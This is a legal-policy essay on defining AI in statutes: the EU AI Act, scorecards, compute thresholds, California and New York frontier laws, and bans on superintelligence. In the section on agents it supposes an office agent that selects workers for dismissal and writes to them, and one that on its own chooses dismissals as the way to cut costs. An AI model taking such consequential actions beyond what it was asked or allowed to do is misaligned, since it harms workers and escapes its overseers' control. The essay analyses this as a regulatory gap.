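To see how much the choice matters, Poretschkin and co-author Tabea Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, a decision tree set the cut-offs for each variable (such as where one income band ends and the next begins), and an automatic procedure selected the variables. For the second, the researchers did both by hand. Both scorecards then used logistic regression to set the weights.

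The automated scorecard reached Level 3 and the manual one only Level 1. On borrowers held back for testing, they ranked defaulters above non-defaulters almost equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The gap was wider on average precision (0.374 against 0.360), which suits rare outcomes better. A rejected applicant probably wouldn't notice any difference, but a lender could argue that only the automated scorecard was an AI system.

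The reading that includes logistic regression seems better. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude software that speeds up the calculation of regressions, not the regressions themselves, and the weather and satellite examples fit that view. Annex III of the Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Lenders often use logistic regression for it, so excluding the method would remove much of what that entry seems designed to cover. However, the Commission's phrase "those models" seems to refer to regressions, and the legislators dropped the recital that had listed the method.

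SPIDeRR, a logistic regression tool that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire, shows how hard the definition is to apply. Villalobos-Quesada checked it against the seven elements. Researchers chose the variables, training set the weights, and the finished tool only performs a fixed calculation. It clearly inferred something during development, but hardly at all in use, and she reaches no firm conclusion about whether it is an AI system. One could argue that the use phase should weigh more because the Act regulates products on the market, but the Commission's two-phase reading makes that argument difficult.

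Villalobos-Quesada worries that developers will treat simple statistical tools as AI just to be safe, and her research group has already seen this happen. The usual concern about opaque AI is weaker for a regression, because its weights can be inspected. But the weights can still reproduce past managers' prejudices, and a worker can inspect them only if the employer discloses them.

In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) worry more about companies escaping the Act. They argue that technically simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. One example is COMPAS, a tool for assessing the risk that an offender will reoffend. They warn of regulatory arbitrage, particularly where a rule-based system incorporates results from statistics or machine learning, and propose "limited controllability" as a better indicator than technical complexity. That criterion is closer to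 the reason for requiring oversight, but a court would still have to decide how limited the control must be.

### The dismissal tool under Article 3(1)

Version A is outside the definition as long as people wrote all of its rules. The Commission would class its arithmetic as basic data processing. The employer doesn't need the exception for dashboards, which wouldn't apply because Version A recommends whom to dismiss.

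The answer becomes uncertain if the target of 90 items an hour came from a statistical model of past workers' performance, even though the spreadsheet would look the same. The employer would say that a person typed the number. The worker would reply that the spreadsheet isn't basic data processing, because that involves no learning "at any stage of the system lifecycle". This is the kind of mixed system that concerns Meinel and colleagues. If a consultant only calculated the average speed of last year's pickers, the worker's argument would be much weaker.

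Version B is an AI system if it uses a neural network or a decision tree. A logistic regression whose measures and cut-offs people chose probably qualifies too, but a vendor could in good faith cite paragraph 42 to argue that it doesn't, and a regulator could not point to a binding text that refutes this argument.

Version C qualifies because it runs on a language model, and the Commission names both deep learning and text generation as examples of AI. A tool would be harder to classify if Version A's formula picked the workers and a language model only wrote their letters. Poretschkin rates a whole system by its most inferential component, which would make the combination AI. The employer would argue that these are two systems and that the one choosing the workers doesn't infer anything. The Act does not define the boundary between systems.

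### Does the boundary matter?

Linklaters suggests that uncertainty about the definition may not matter much in practice. The firm describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", since its main duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Once a system meets the definition, the duties that apply depend mostly on whether the Act lists its use. If a regulator wrongly classed a photo-sorting program as AI, its maker would face few duties or none. Linklaters adds that the technology behind the highly regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to leave no doubt that it is AI.

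This reply works for most software and answers much of the complaint that the definition is vague. It works less well for credit scoring and dismissals, where a simple method can be enough. Annex III also applies only to AI systems, so listing a use there doesn't cover software that the definition excludes. Worker management is listed, but that doesn't help a picker whom Version A selected. The uncertainty affects a small share of software, but some of that software makes decisions about people's jobs and credit.

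### Amendments and court cases

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) has not changed since the Act was adopted. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It revised the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions of company size, but did not amend Article 3(1).

The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted the definition either. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identified two references from Bulgaria as the first cases to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith argued in May that neither could yet succeed under that article. In one, the national court asks whether a mobile phone customer may learn how an automated system calculated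 the bills (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

The other, more relevant case concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The national court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system when it helps an expert prepare a report for a judge. To answer yes, the Court would first have to treat the program as an AI system. But EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which still listed the case as pending in August 2026, suggests the Court could answer no without addressing inference. The relevant entry in Annex III covers systems used by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority.

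## Can a legal definition be technology-neutral?

A legislature can write a definition that treats every technology it knows about fairly, but it can't guarantee fair treatment of technologies that don't exist yet. A definition general enough to cover them may be too vague for anyone to follow. Part of the dispute arises because people use "neutral" for three different aims.

### What people mean by "neutral"

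Technology-neutral drafting can have three aims. The first is to regulate effects and leave the means open, as an emissions trading scheme does by rewarding factories for emitting less carbon and letting them choose how. The second is to treat competing technologies alike, so that a worker has the same rights whether a formula or a neural network selected her for dismissal. The third is to make the law last, so drafters choose general words in the hope that the statute will still work in twenty years.

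A law can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. For example, a statute that treats Versions A and B exactly alike has to ignore the training data behind Version B, even though those data can cause harm that a written formula can't.

In EU law the principle first appeared in Directive 2002/21/EC, the framework for electronic communications networks. The directive defines neutral regulation, in part, as regulation that does not impose a particular type of technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read this as a rule that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. They add that nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral without an economic analysis of its effects.

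Ojanen (2025), in *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation*, says the telecommunications framework adapted fairly well to later changes, but doubts that technology neutrality transfers easily to AI. A telephone network has one clear purpose, and its failures are mostly operational, such as outages. AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, so their regulators have to make political choices about fairness that the market won't settle.

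Scholars complained early on that the term "technology neutrality" was used loosely. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that its supporters used it in different senses, variously wanting laws to last, to treat online and offline activity equally, or to encourage people to adopt the regulated technology. Canada's Supreme Court relied on technological neutrality in copyright cases in 2012, but Hutchison writes in *Technological Neutrality Explained & Applied to CBC v. SODRAC* that no one "quite knows exactly what it means". In *Technological Neutrality*, Craig identifies three competing approaches in copyright case law alone and argues that courts should sometimes recalibrate rights for a new technology instead of just extending them to it.

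Canadians disagreed again over the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the part of the failed Bill C-27 that would have regulated AI. Law professor Ignacio Cofone told a parliamentary committee that legislators should base standards on risk and avoid writing rules for the technologies of a couple of years ago (openparliament.ca). Another witness, the researcher Christelle Tessono, said that "neutral and future-proof" also meant definitions that are "narrow and specific to current trends in artificial intelligence" (openparliament.ca). Tessono also described a ban on systems that process biometric data as technologically neutral.

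Tessono's request, taken literally, was for what Cofone warned against. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because Tessono also wanted definitions to cover a system's design and deployment as well as its outputs, and wanted rules for the settings where people use AI, such as schools and hospitals. The bill relied on a list of techniques followed by a catch-all. Everyone involved could support a neutral, future-proof law and still disagree about how to word it.

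### Why general wording can't guarantee a lasting law

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes four problems that new technology can cause for the law. It can create a need for special laws, make it uncertain how existing rules apply, leave those rules covering too much or too little, or remove the reason for having them. Technology-neutral drafting is meant to prevent the last three, but Bennett Moses uses the example of car brakes to show why it can't.

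Suppose a law requires every new car to have anti-lock brakes. Because this favours one technology, the legislature replaces it with a performance test that requires the car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. The test treats every known kind of brake alike. Then a company builds a car that has poor brakes but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, so it protects people just as well but fails the test. The legislature could write a more general rule that forbids harmful collisions with objects in the road, but that would miss vehicles that fly. Only a rule as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" covers every possible vehicle, and no engineer could design a car from it.

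The same exercise works for the warehouse's dismissal tool.

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A person must review any dismissal chosen by a neural network | Misses decision trees, regressions and the formula in Version A |
| A person must review any dismissal chosen by software that learned from data | Misses Version A |
| A person must review any dismissal chosen by a computer | Misses a quota that a clerk works out on paper |
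| Nobody may lose a job because of an unchecked record | Misses little, but employers will argue about what counts as checking |
| Employers must treat workers fairly | Misses nothing, and tells a manager almost nothing |

Bennett Moses advises drafters to choose the most general goal that still gives a law that works in practice. For dismissals, that is probably the third or fourth row. Colorado's definition, which covers technology that computes an output used in a decision about someone, is close to the third. Some goals can be much more general. Rules against accumulating market power, for instance, should treat an unforeseen technology fairly without amendment.

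Careful definitions also help a little. A drafter who means any preserved communication can say so instead of writing "document". But no lawmaker in 1800 would have foreseen that the word "mother" could become ambiguous because one woman can carry another's genetic child. Bennett Moses concludes that no single statute can be technology-neutral, only a whole legal system in which agencies, courts and law reform bodies keep correcting the rules.

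Koops (2006) reached a similar compromise a year earlier in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, arguing that legislation should be abstract enough to last as technology changes but still provide enough legal certainty. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how quickly the technology is changing and how urgently people need legal certainty. Koops suggests open-ended provisions with concrete rules beneath them, and periodic evaluation of both.

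### How two surveillance laws aged

American surveillance law offers a test, because Congress has drafted it in both styles.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, whether agents needed a court order could depend on the medium that carried a message. When a foreigner abroad telephoned someone in the United States, agents generally needed an order to tap the call inside the country if it went by cable, but usually not if it went by satellite. This was because the Act covered radio communications only when everyone on the call was in the United States. By the mid-2000s, fibre-optic cables carried most international calls, and officials told Congress that they and the surveillance court were spending considerable resources on orders for suspects overseas. Judges could hardly fix this by interpretation, since a fibre-optic cable is plainly a cable. Congress removed the distinction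 for foreigners abroad, temporarily in 2007 and then through a longer-lasting statute in 2008.

It is disputed whether the law simply went out of date. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, found the officials' account exaggerated, because undersea cables already carried a large share of international calls in 1978. If Kris is right, Congress may have treated cable and radio differently on purpose. In that case, the appeal to neutrality made a policy change look like a routine update.

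Congress took the functional approach in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. The Act requires telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police can tap, and it covers any equipment or service that lets customers "originate, terminate, or direct communications". Although the hearings had dealt almost entirely with digital telephone exchanges, the Federal Communications Commission applied the Act in 2005 to broadband and to internet calls that connect with the telephone network. Universities and libraries objected that they would have to build surveillance into their own systems, and argued that broadband was an "information service", which the Act exempts. A federal appeals court sided with the agency.

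The wording of the functional statute held up better, since it covered a new technology without an amendment. But an agency and a few judges settled a question about internet surveillance that Congress had barely discussed. As Ojanen notes, the legal scholar Paul Ohm prefers specific laws in many cases for this reason. A specific law stops working when people abandon the technology it names, so the legislature has to debate the subject again. This is only safe if some general rule applies in the meantime. In American surveillance law, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches serves as that rule, but a dismissed picker may have no similar protection.

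Courts sometimes interpret an old text in a technology-neutral way. Leenes describes a Dutch Supreme Court case about whether a provision on property covered electricity. The judges reasoned that the provision's purpose was to protect an owner's assets, and that electricity counted because people can control, transfer, store and value it. A court could read an AI statute the same way if the statute's purpose were equally clear.

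Copyright is the main evidence that technology-neutral wording can fail even to make a law last. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, notes that American copyright law has relied on technology-neutral rules for about four decades, yet Congress has revised it many times and equivalent technologies have been treated differently. Greenberg would write rules for known technologies, keep the wording general within each field, and let courts and agencies decide how to treat new ones. In *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, Linford (2016) accepts much of this but blames some of the errors on judges who did not follow the neutral approach. The number of revisions is also weak evidence about the effect of wording, because rich industries on every side of copyright would lobby for amendments anyway.

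### Should a statute mention AI at all?

Critics of AI legislation often point out that a law about AI has already singled out a technology, but they draw incompatible conclusions from this.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* in January 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The Center accepts special rules where AI brings risks that other software lacks, but it sees such risks only in machine-learning systems that people can't interpret, and it would limit the Act to those systems. Ojanen correctly replies that this asks for a technology-specific law, because somebody would have to separate one kind of AI from another. Such a law would also leave out a dismissal score that uses logistic regression, because people can interpret logistic regression.

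The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, opposes all AI regulation. Its *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) appeared just after the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year federal limit on state AI laws. The paper calls AI a marketing term and challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from the definition in Colorado's 2024 statute. A court could exclude a switch by holding that it doesn't infer anything, so the example, like Weitzel's sundial, mainly shows loose drafting.

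AEI's more serious argument is that the law should "address wrongs as wrongs" whatever instrument caused them. Killing someone is illegal whether the killer uses a hammer or a machine that runs AI, and neither that law nor a ban on discrimination needs to define AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the point from history, saying that from the printing press to deepfakes, frightened lawmakers have written "bespoke but brittle rules" that protect established companies, when the general tools of the common law could already address the problems.

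In "When Not to Define AI", the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia argues more moderately that AI often makes harms more visible, more widespread or harder to trace, but rarely creates new ones. Garcia also observes that terms such as "consequential decision" often determine who has duties, in which case drafters might not need to define AI. The handbook has some evidence for this, since definitions based on decisions needed no update after ChatGPT's release.

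The argument for regulating wrongs works for discrimination, which is illegal however an employer does it, but it doesn't help when the harm isn't a legal wrong. Most American workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. A warehouse picker who loses her job because a broken scanner understated her speed has been harmed, but she usually has no legal claim. A legislature could outlaw all mistaken dismissals, whether by people or machines. That law would be technology-neutral, but it would change employment law much more than requiring a manager to check a computer's output.

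Even where a wrong exists, a worker can't show that a score was biased if she doesn't know the score existed, so she needs notice. A duty to give notice must say when it applies, but it doesn't have to mention AI. Garcia's position therefore holds for many laws about decisions, while AEI's leaves too many workers with nothing to enforce.

### Risks that depend on how a system works

Some critics worry, conversely, that a neutral law overlooks dangers peculiar to certain systems. Ojanen points out that large models can show abilities nobody programmed into them, and that machine learning projects past social patterns, including discriminatory ones, into the future. Neutral rules can also entrench whichever technology already dominates the market. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further, rejecting the EU's whole search for lasting rules and arguing that AI's emergent properties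 can't be predicted. But unpredictability is at least as much a problem for technology-specific rules, because legislators can't name a technology they don't foresee.

The dismissal tool shows where the worry is justified. A law could sensibly require the vendor of Version B to examine the records of past dismissals, but that duty would be meaningless for Version A. Version C, the agent, needs to stop and wait before it sends a letter.

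These reasons support different duties for different systems more strongly than they support a narrow definition. A statute can cover all three versions with one technology-neutral definition and still require an examination of training data for systems that use it. Article 10 of the AI Act already makes a similar distinction among high-risk systems.

### Who fills in a general text?

General wording makes a law harder to comply with. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains that a company can easily follow a rule that requires a specific component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a rule that requires a level of performance. Small firms find this hardest. Some regulators reduce the uncertainty by giving examples of technologies that would comply. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI also rely on examples,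 though the one about logistic regression has added to the uncertainty.

Someone also has to decide what a law's general terms require. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC do much of this work. Providers can then show compliance by following the standards, and in many cases they can assess themselves. Ojanen objects that industry dominates these organisations and that they will settle questions about people's rights in technical language, with little public scrutiny.

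In the United States, courts have gained power over such questions. According to Cavello and colleagues, Congress used to leave agencies to interpret definitions and keep them current. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Cavello and colleagues infer that Congress can no longer give agencies this responsibility, which goes too far because Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to make rules. But if Congress merely writes something vague, a judge now has the last word on what it means.

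This objection to neutral drafting is sound, and a legislature should count it as a disadvantage. But specific drafting can also take decisions away from parliament, because a narrow text gives a good deal of influence to the vendor who designs the next product to fall just outside it.

### The AI Act as a test case

Ojanen examined how these arguments developed in the EU by analysing nine policy documents that refer to neutrality or future-proofing. Five came from EU institutions: the 2021 proposal, the final Act, the Commission's answers to common questions, a European Parliament page, and a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The other four were a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a statement by DOT Europe and other industry groups, and a statement by civil society organisations.

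The documents mostly treat "neutral" and "future-proof" as synonyms and rarely define either. Industry groups emphasized leaving room for new products, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people's rights. The EU institutions tried to achieve both. Ojanen then assessed the Act on three factors that affect how long a law stays useful.

| Factor | Where neutrality helped | Where it caused trouble |
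|---|---|---|
| Scope | A broad definition can take in new kinds of system | Regulating only by intended use left out general-purpose models |
| Anticipating risk | Risk levels mostly follow a system's use, whatever the technique | Providers need only manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and standards bodies work out the details |
| Enforcement | Regulators can adapt guidance and update parts of the Act | Changes can escape parliamentary debate |

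Ojanen's main finding is that the Act's departures from neutrality helped it keep up with technology. The 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models. Legislators eventually added a chapter on them, with stricter duties above a certain amount of training computation. France, Germany and Italy had protested that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and DOT Europe objected on similar grounds. Ojanen agrees that the chapter partly breaches neutrality, but argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without it. The important question is whether a provision widens or narrows the law's coverage as technology changes.

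Ojanen's argument about scope is persuasive, but it is not yet evidence that the Act has lasted, because Ojanen studied documents rather than enforcement and published in 2025, before most of the duties applied. Ojanen concedes that the Act's durability is "merely potential" and fears that current appetite for deregulation may be the greatest threat to it. The analysis also comes close to equating durability with breadth, but a broad law can still go out of date if, for instance, it relies on a numerical threshold that developers soon exceed.

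The Commission has less power to update the Act than Ojanen suggests. Ojanen writes that the Commission can revise the definition of AI through delegated acts, which are changes made under powers granted by the legislature. The 2021 proposal would have let it amend the annex of AI techniques, but the adopted Act does not let it amend the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission can add high-risk uses, but only within areas that Annex III already names. Employment is one of them, so the Commission could list a new way of using AI to manage pickers, but it could not bring Version A within the definition of an AI system.

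## Do the definitions reach general-purpose models, agents and later systems?

The definition of AI in the EU's 2021 proposal covered ChatGPT, because large language models use machine learning, which was on the proposal's list of techniques. But the proposal then classified systems by their provider's intended use, and this did not work for ChatGPT. Agents raise a similar problem, because they usually meet the definition of AI but are hard to place in the categories and numerical thresholds that determine which duties apply.

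### Why the 2021 proposal missed general-purpose models

The Commission said its definition was meant to be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. Under the proposal, a stand-alone system was high-risk if its intended purpose was on a list. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determined that purpose. This test covers Version B, the learned score, because the vendor sells it for choosing whom to dismiss. But the developer of a large language model describes no such use and could truthfully say the model is for reading and writing text. That purpose isn't on the list, so the strict duties would not apply.

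The obligations would have fallen on whichever company turned the model into a tool for dismissing workers. That company would have been responsible for training data it had never seen and for faults in a model it couldn't retrain.

OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could already translate, summarise and answer questions, almost a year before the proposal. The drafters' assumption that software has a specific purpose was therefore already out of date, so this isn't proof that legislators can't foresee technology.

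National governments began to revise the text before ChatGPT became widely known. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, would have let the Commission extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems later. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models". In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for these models.

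The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models regulates the model, meaning the trained weights, separately from any system built around it. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream system. The definition does not depend on the model's intended purpose. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

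This solved the problem of purpose, but "significant" generality has no obvious minimum, so the EU counts the calculations used to train a model.

### The EU's two compute thresholds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with decimals. The first threshold is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

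This figure is only an indication. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above it still falls outside the chapter if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and that a model below it can fall inside if it is general enough. The Commission settled on the figure late. Its working paper had proposed 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Even at the higher figure, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation, and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

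The second threshold is in the Act itself, where Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model just above the threshold was near the front of the field in 2023, while a new one just above it probably isn't, but the Act still presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities.

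### Calculating training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its training computation. Text enters the model in fragments called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

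For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released models of roughly these two sizes in 2024, and only the larger one exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over 10^23 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
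|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. If 100 billion of the 2 trillion were active for each token, training would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

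A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's test, as described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out how much computation trained the original, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

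This test will exempt most employers and their vendors. Suppose a vendor adapts the 70-billion-parameter model to the warehouse by training it further on 100 million tokens of personnel records. That takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, but the test requires more than 2.1 × 10^24, 50,000 times as much. The vendor would still be the provider of the dismissal system it sells, with all the high-risk duties of that role, but it would not be responsible for the underlying model.

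### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, calls a foundation model "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The 400-billion-parameter model above is well short of California's threshold and would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach it. Heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

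New York's initial definition was more elaborate. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the law, known as the RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025. The law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

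Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act with reservations about "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final version covers the same models as California's law. California's law has no distillation clause, so New York appears to have dropped its own.

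The amendment also changed the test for who counts as a large developer from computation to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York copied both the term and the framework requirements from California. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

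Revenue is a sensible measure of which companies can afford paperwork, but a weak indicator of how dangerous their models are. A new laboratory with billions in investment and few customers could train a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties.

### What training compute misses

A fixed compute threshold can become under-inclusive and over-inclusive at once. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance each year. If a model takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, an equally capable one would take 1.8 × 10^25 next year and 9 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so developers of fairly ordinary models start to exceed the threshold.

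The thresholds also exclude computation used after training. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, which often improves the result. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 200 times as much. The second answer may be far better, but the extra computation does not change the model's legal status, and neither does running a thousand copies together.

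Distillation is harder to assess. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the Commission's indicative figure. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the count should also include generating the synthetic data, which took another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is well above the Commission's figure but well below the second threshold. However, the recital doesn't mention the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model, the source of most of the small model's ability. New York's original clause covered this case directly, so its apparent removal is a pity.

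Compute is still a good first filter because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A regulator can also check the figure without agreeing on what "capable" means. The EU uses compute as a first filter, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it isn't a frontier model however capable it is.

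### How the thresholds can change

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act when technological changes, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, make it necessary. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act within a few months. The Commission has much less power over the definition of an AI system, which it can explain but not change.

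Designation is better suited to a single unusual model. The Commission can classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the number of business users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A distilled model or one that reasons at length could qualify.

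Both powers depend on the Commission being willing to use them against companies that will object. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, almost a year after the Act entered into force. The Commission did raise the figure in the guidelines from 10^22 to 10^23, which it could do without anyone's approval because that figure isn't binding. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

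American legislatures have kept more control. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The department can presumably clarify terms, but a developer would probably sue if the department tried to change the 10^26 figure without clear permission.

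S. 2938, a federal bill from 2025, proposes a compromise. According to Congress Docket's summary, it defines advanced AI by the same 10^26 operations but lets the Secretary of Energy write an alternative definition, subject to Congress's approval. That would preserve democratic control, but Congress has passed little AI legislation, and a definition that needs its approval might not change much faster than a statute.

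New York's experience suggests that ordinary amendment can be quick when a governor insists. The state rewrote its coverage rules within about three months of the first signature, before anyone had to comply. But the changes mostly narrowed the law, and I doubt a legislature would move as fast to widen a law against the industry's wishes.

### Do agents fit the existing definitions?

Like other agents built on language models, Version C is an AI system under the AI Act. The duties that come with it are harder to determine and depend on how the warehouse company got it.

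If a vendor sells Version C for managing staff, its intended purpose is on the AI Act's list and the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. The company might instead subscribe to a general office agent that books travel, answers email and updates spreadsheets. A manager then types "deal with this month's underperformers", and the agent chooses six people and writes to them, which is a use its vendor never intended.

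Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The warehouse company would then have to provide technical documentation, manage risks and complete a conformity assessment for software it rents by the month. This formally closes the gap, but few managers who type one sentence into an office assistant will realise that they have made their employer a provider.

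The rule also assumes that a person chose the new purpose, but an agent may select one while it runs. This differs from the problem in 2021, which was that models had no intended purpose. Suppose the manager asks the agent only to cut labour costs by a tenth, and the agent chooses dismissals as the method. The provider didn't intend that use, and it's doubtful that the company did. A tribunal would probably hold the company responsible because it gave the agent the goal and access to the personnel database, but the Act's text doesn't clearly require this.

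Another gap arises when one company trains a model and a different company builds an agent from it. Rules for general-purpose models apply to the first company. The second company gives the model tools, memory and permission to act, which can make it much more useful, and more dangerous, without adding any training compute. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's tools and autonomy, but only when deciding whether to designate the model.

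American legislators have generally treated models and decisions as separate subjects of regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes automated decision systems as "relatively simple tools used for the narrow purpose of making future predictions", and contrasts them with advanced frontier models. Version C could be an automated decision system that runs on a frontier model. In that case, the model's developer has duties under SB 53 about catastrophic risk, and the warehouse has duties under SB 947 about dismissals. Neither law contains much about the intermediary that connected the model to the email system.

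Laws that define covered systems by their role in a decision handle agents best. Colorado's definition depends on the output's role in a decision, so it doesn't matter whether anyone planned for the agent to dismiss people. An employer could argue that an agent performs actions and doesn't compute an "output", but Version C has to select a worker before it can write to her. Whether the law covers such a system is a separate question from how people should supervise it.

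### Defining systems by what they can do

A statute can also define AI by its abilities rather than by its technique, purpose or computation. Bills against superintelligence do this because the systems they target are not thought to exist yet. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the US and the UK had proposed bans.

The most detailed is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. Its definition seems to have changed during drafting. The definition in an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and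 jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The narrower second version is sensible because a system that merely matches people at many tasks might already exist. But someone still has to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to compare the system with. Beating the average person at most tasks is much easier than beating the best expert.

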